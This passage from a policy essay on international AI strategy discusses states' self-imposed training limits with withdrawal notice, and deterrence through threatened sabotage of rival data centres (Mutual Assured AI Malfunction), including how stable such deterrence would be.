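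The state could also declare limits on its own training and the conditions under which it would drop them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 operations and ban training above a much higher threshold. For withdrawal from a treaty of this kind, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the time in which a state outside the treaty might build a frontier data centre. A restrained state could promise the same notice before resuming general AI, which would make a surprise return less likely and give its rival less reason to rush. But if the state did no work until the notice ended, it would need four more months to reach today's frontier, or 11 months instead of 7 in the table's first case.

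The third reply is to threaten the rival's project directly. Katzke and Futerman cite the danger of preventive attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the same danger as a deterrent. States would avoid bids for dominance through AI because they would expect their rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

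A restrained state could sabotage a rival's data centre without having general AI of its own, so relying on sabotage would reduce its need for breakout capacity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, describes an escalation ladder from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. This arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it, and companies and most middle powers could do neither.

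A restrained state may become less able to see and sabotage a rival's AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A restrained state's cyberweapons might also fall behind the defences of a rival with general AI. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI vary dramatically, and that the estimate by Hendrycks and his co-authors is near the top of the range.

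Threats of sabotage also make the hedge more dangerous. If a restrained state restarted its general AI programme at full speed, its rival would have the same reason to attack that the state had claimed for itself. The state could lower that danger by restarting slowly and under inspection, but it would restart only if it believed it was running out of time, so it would be under pressure to move fast.
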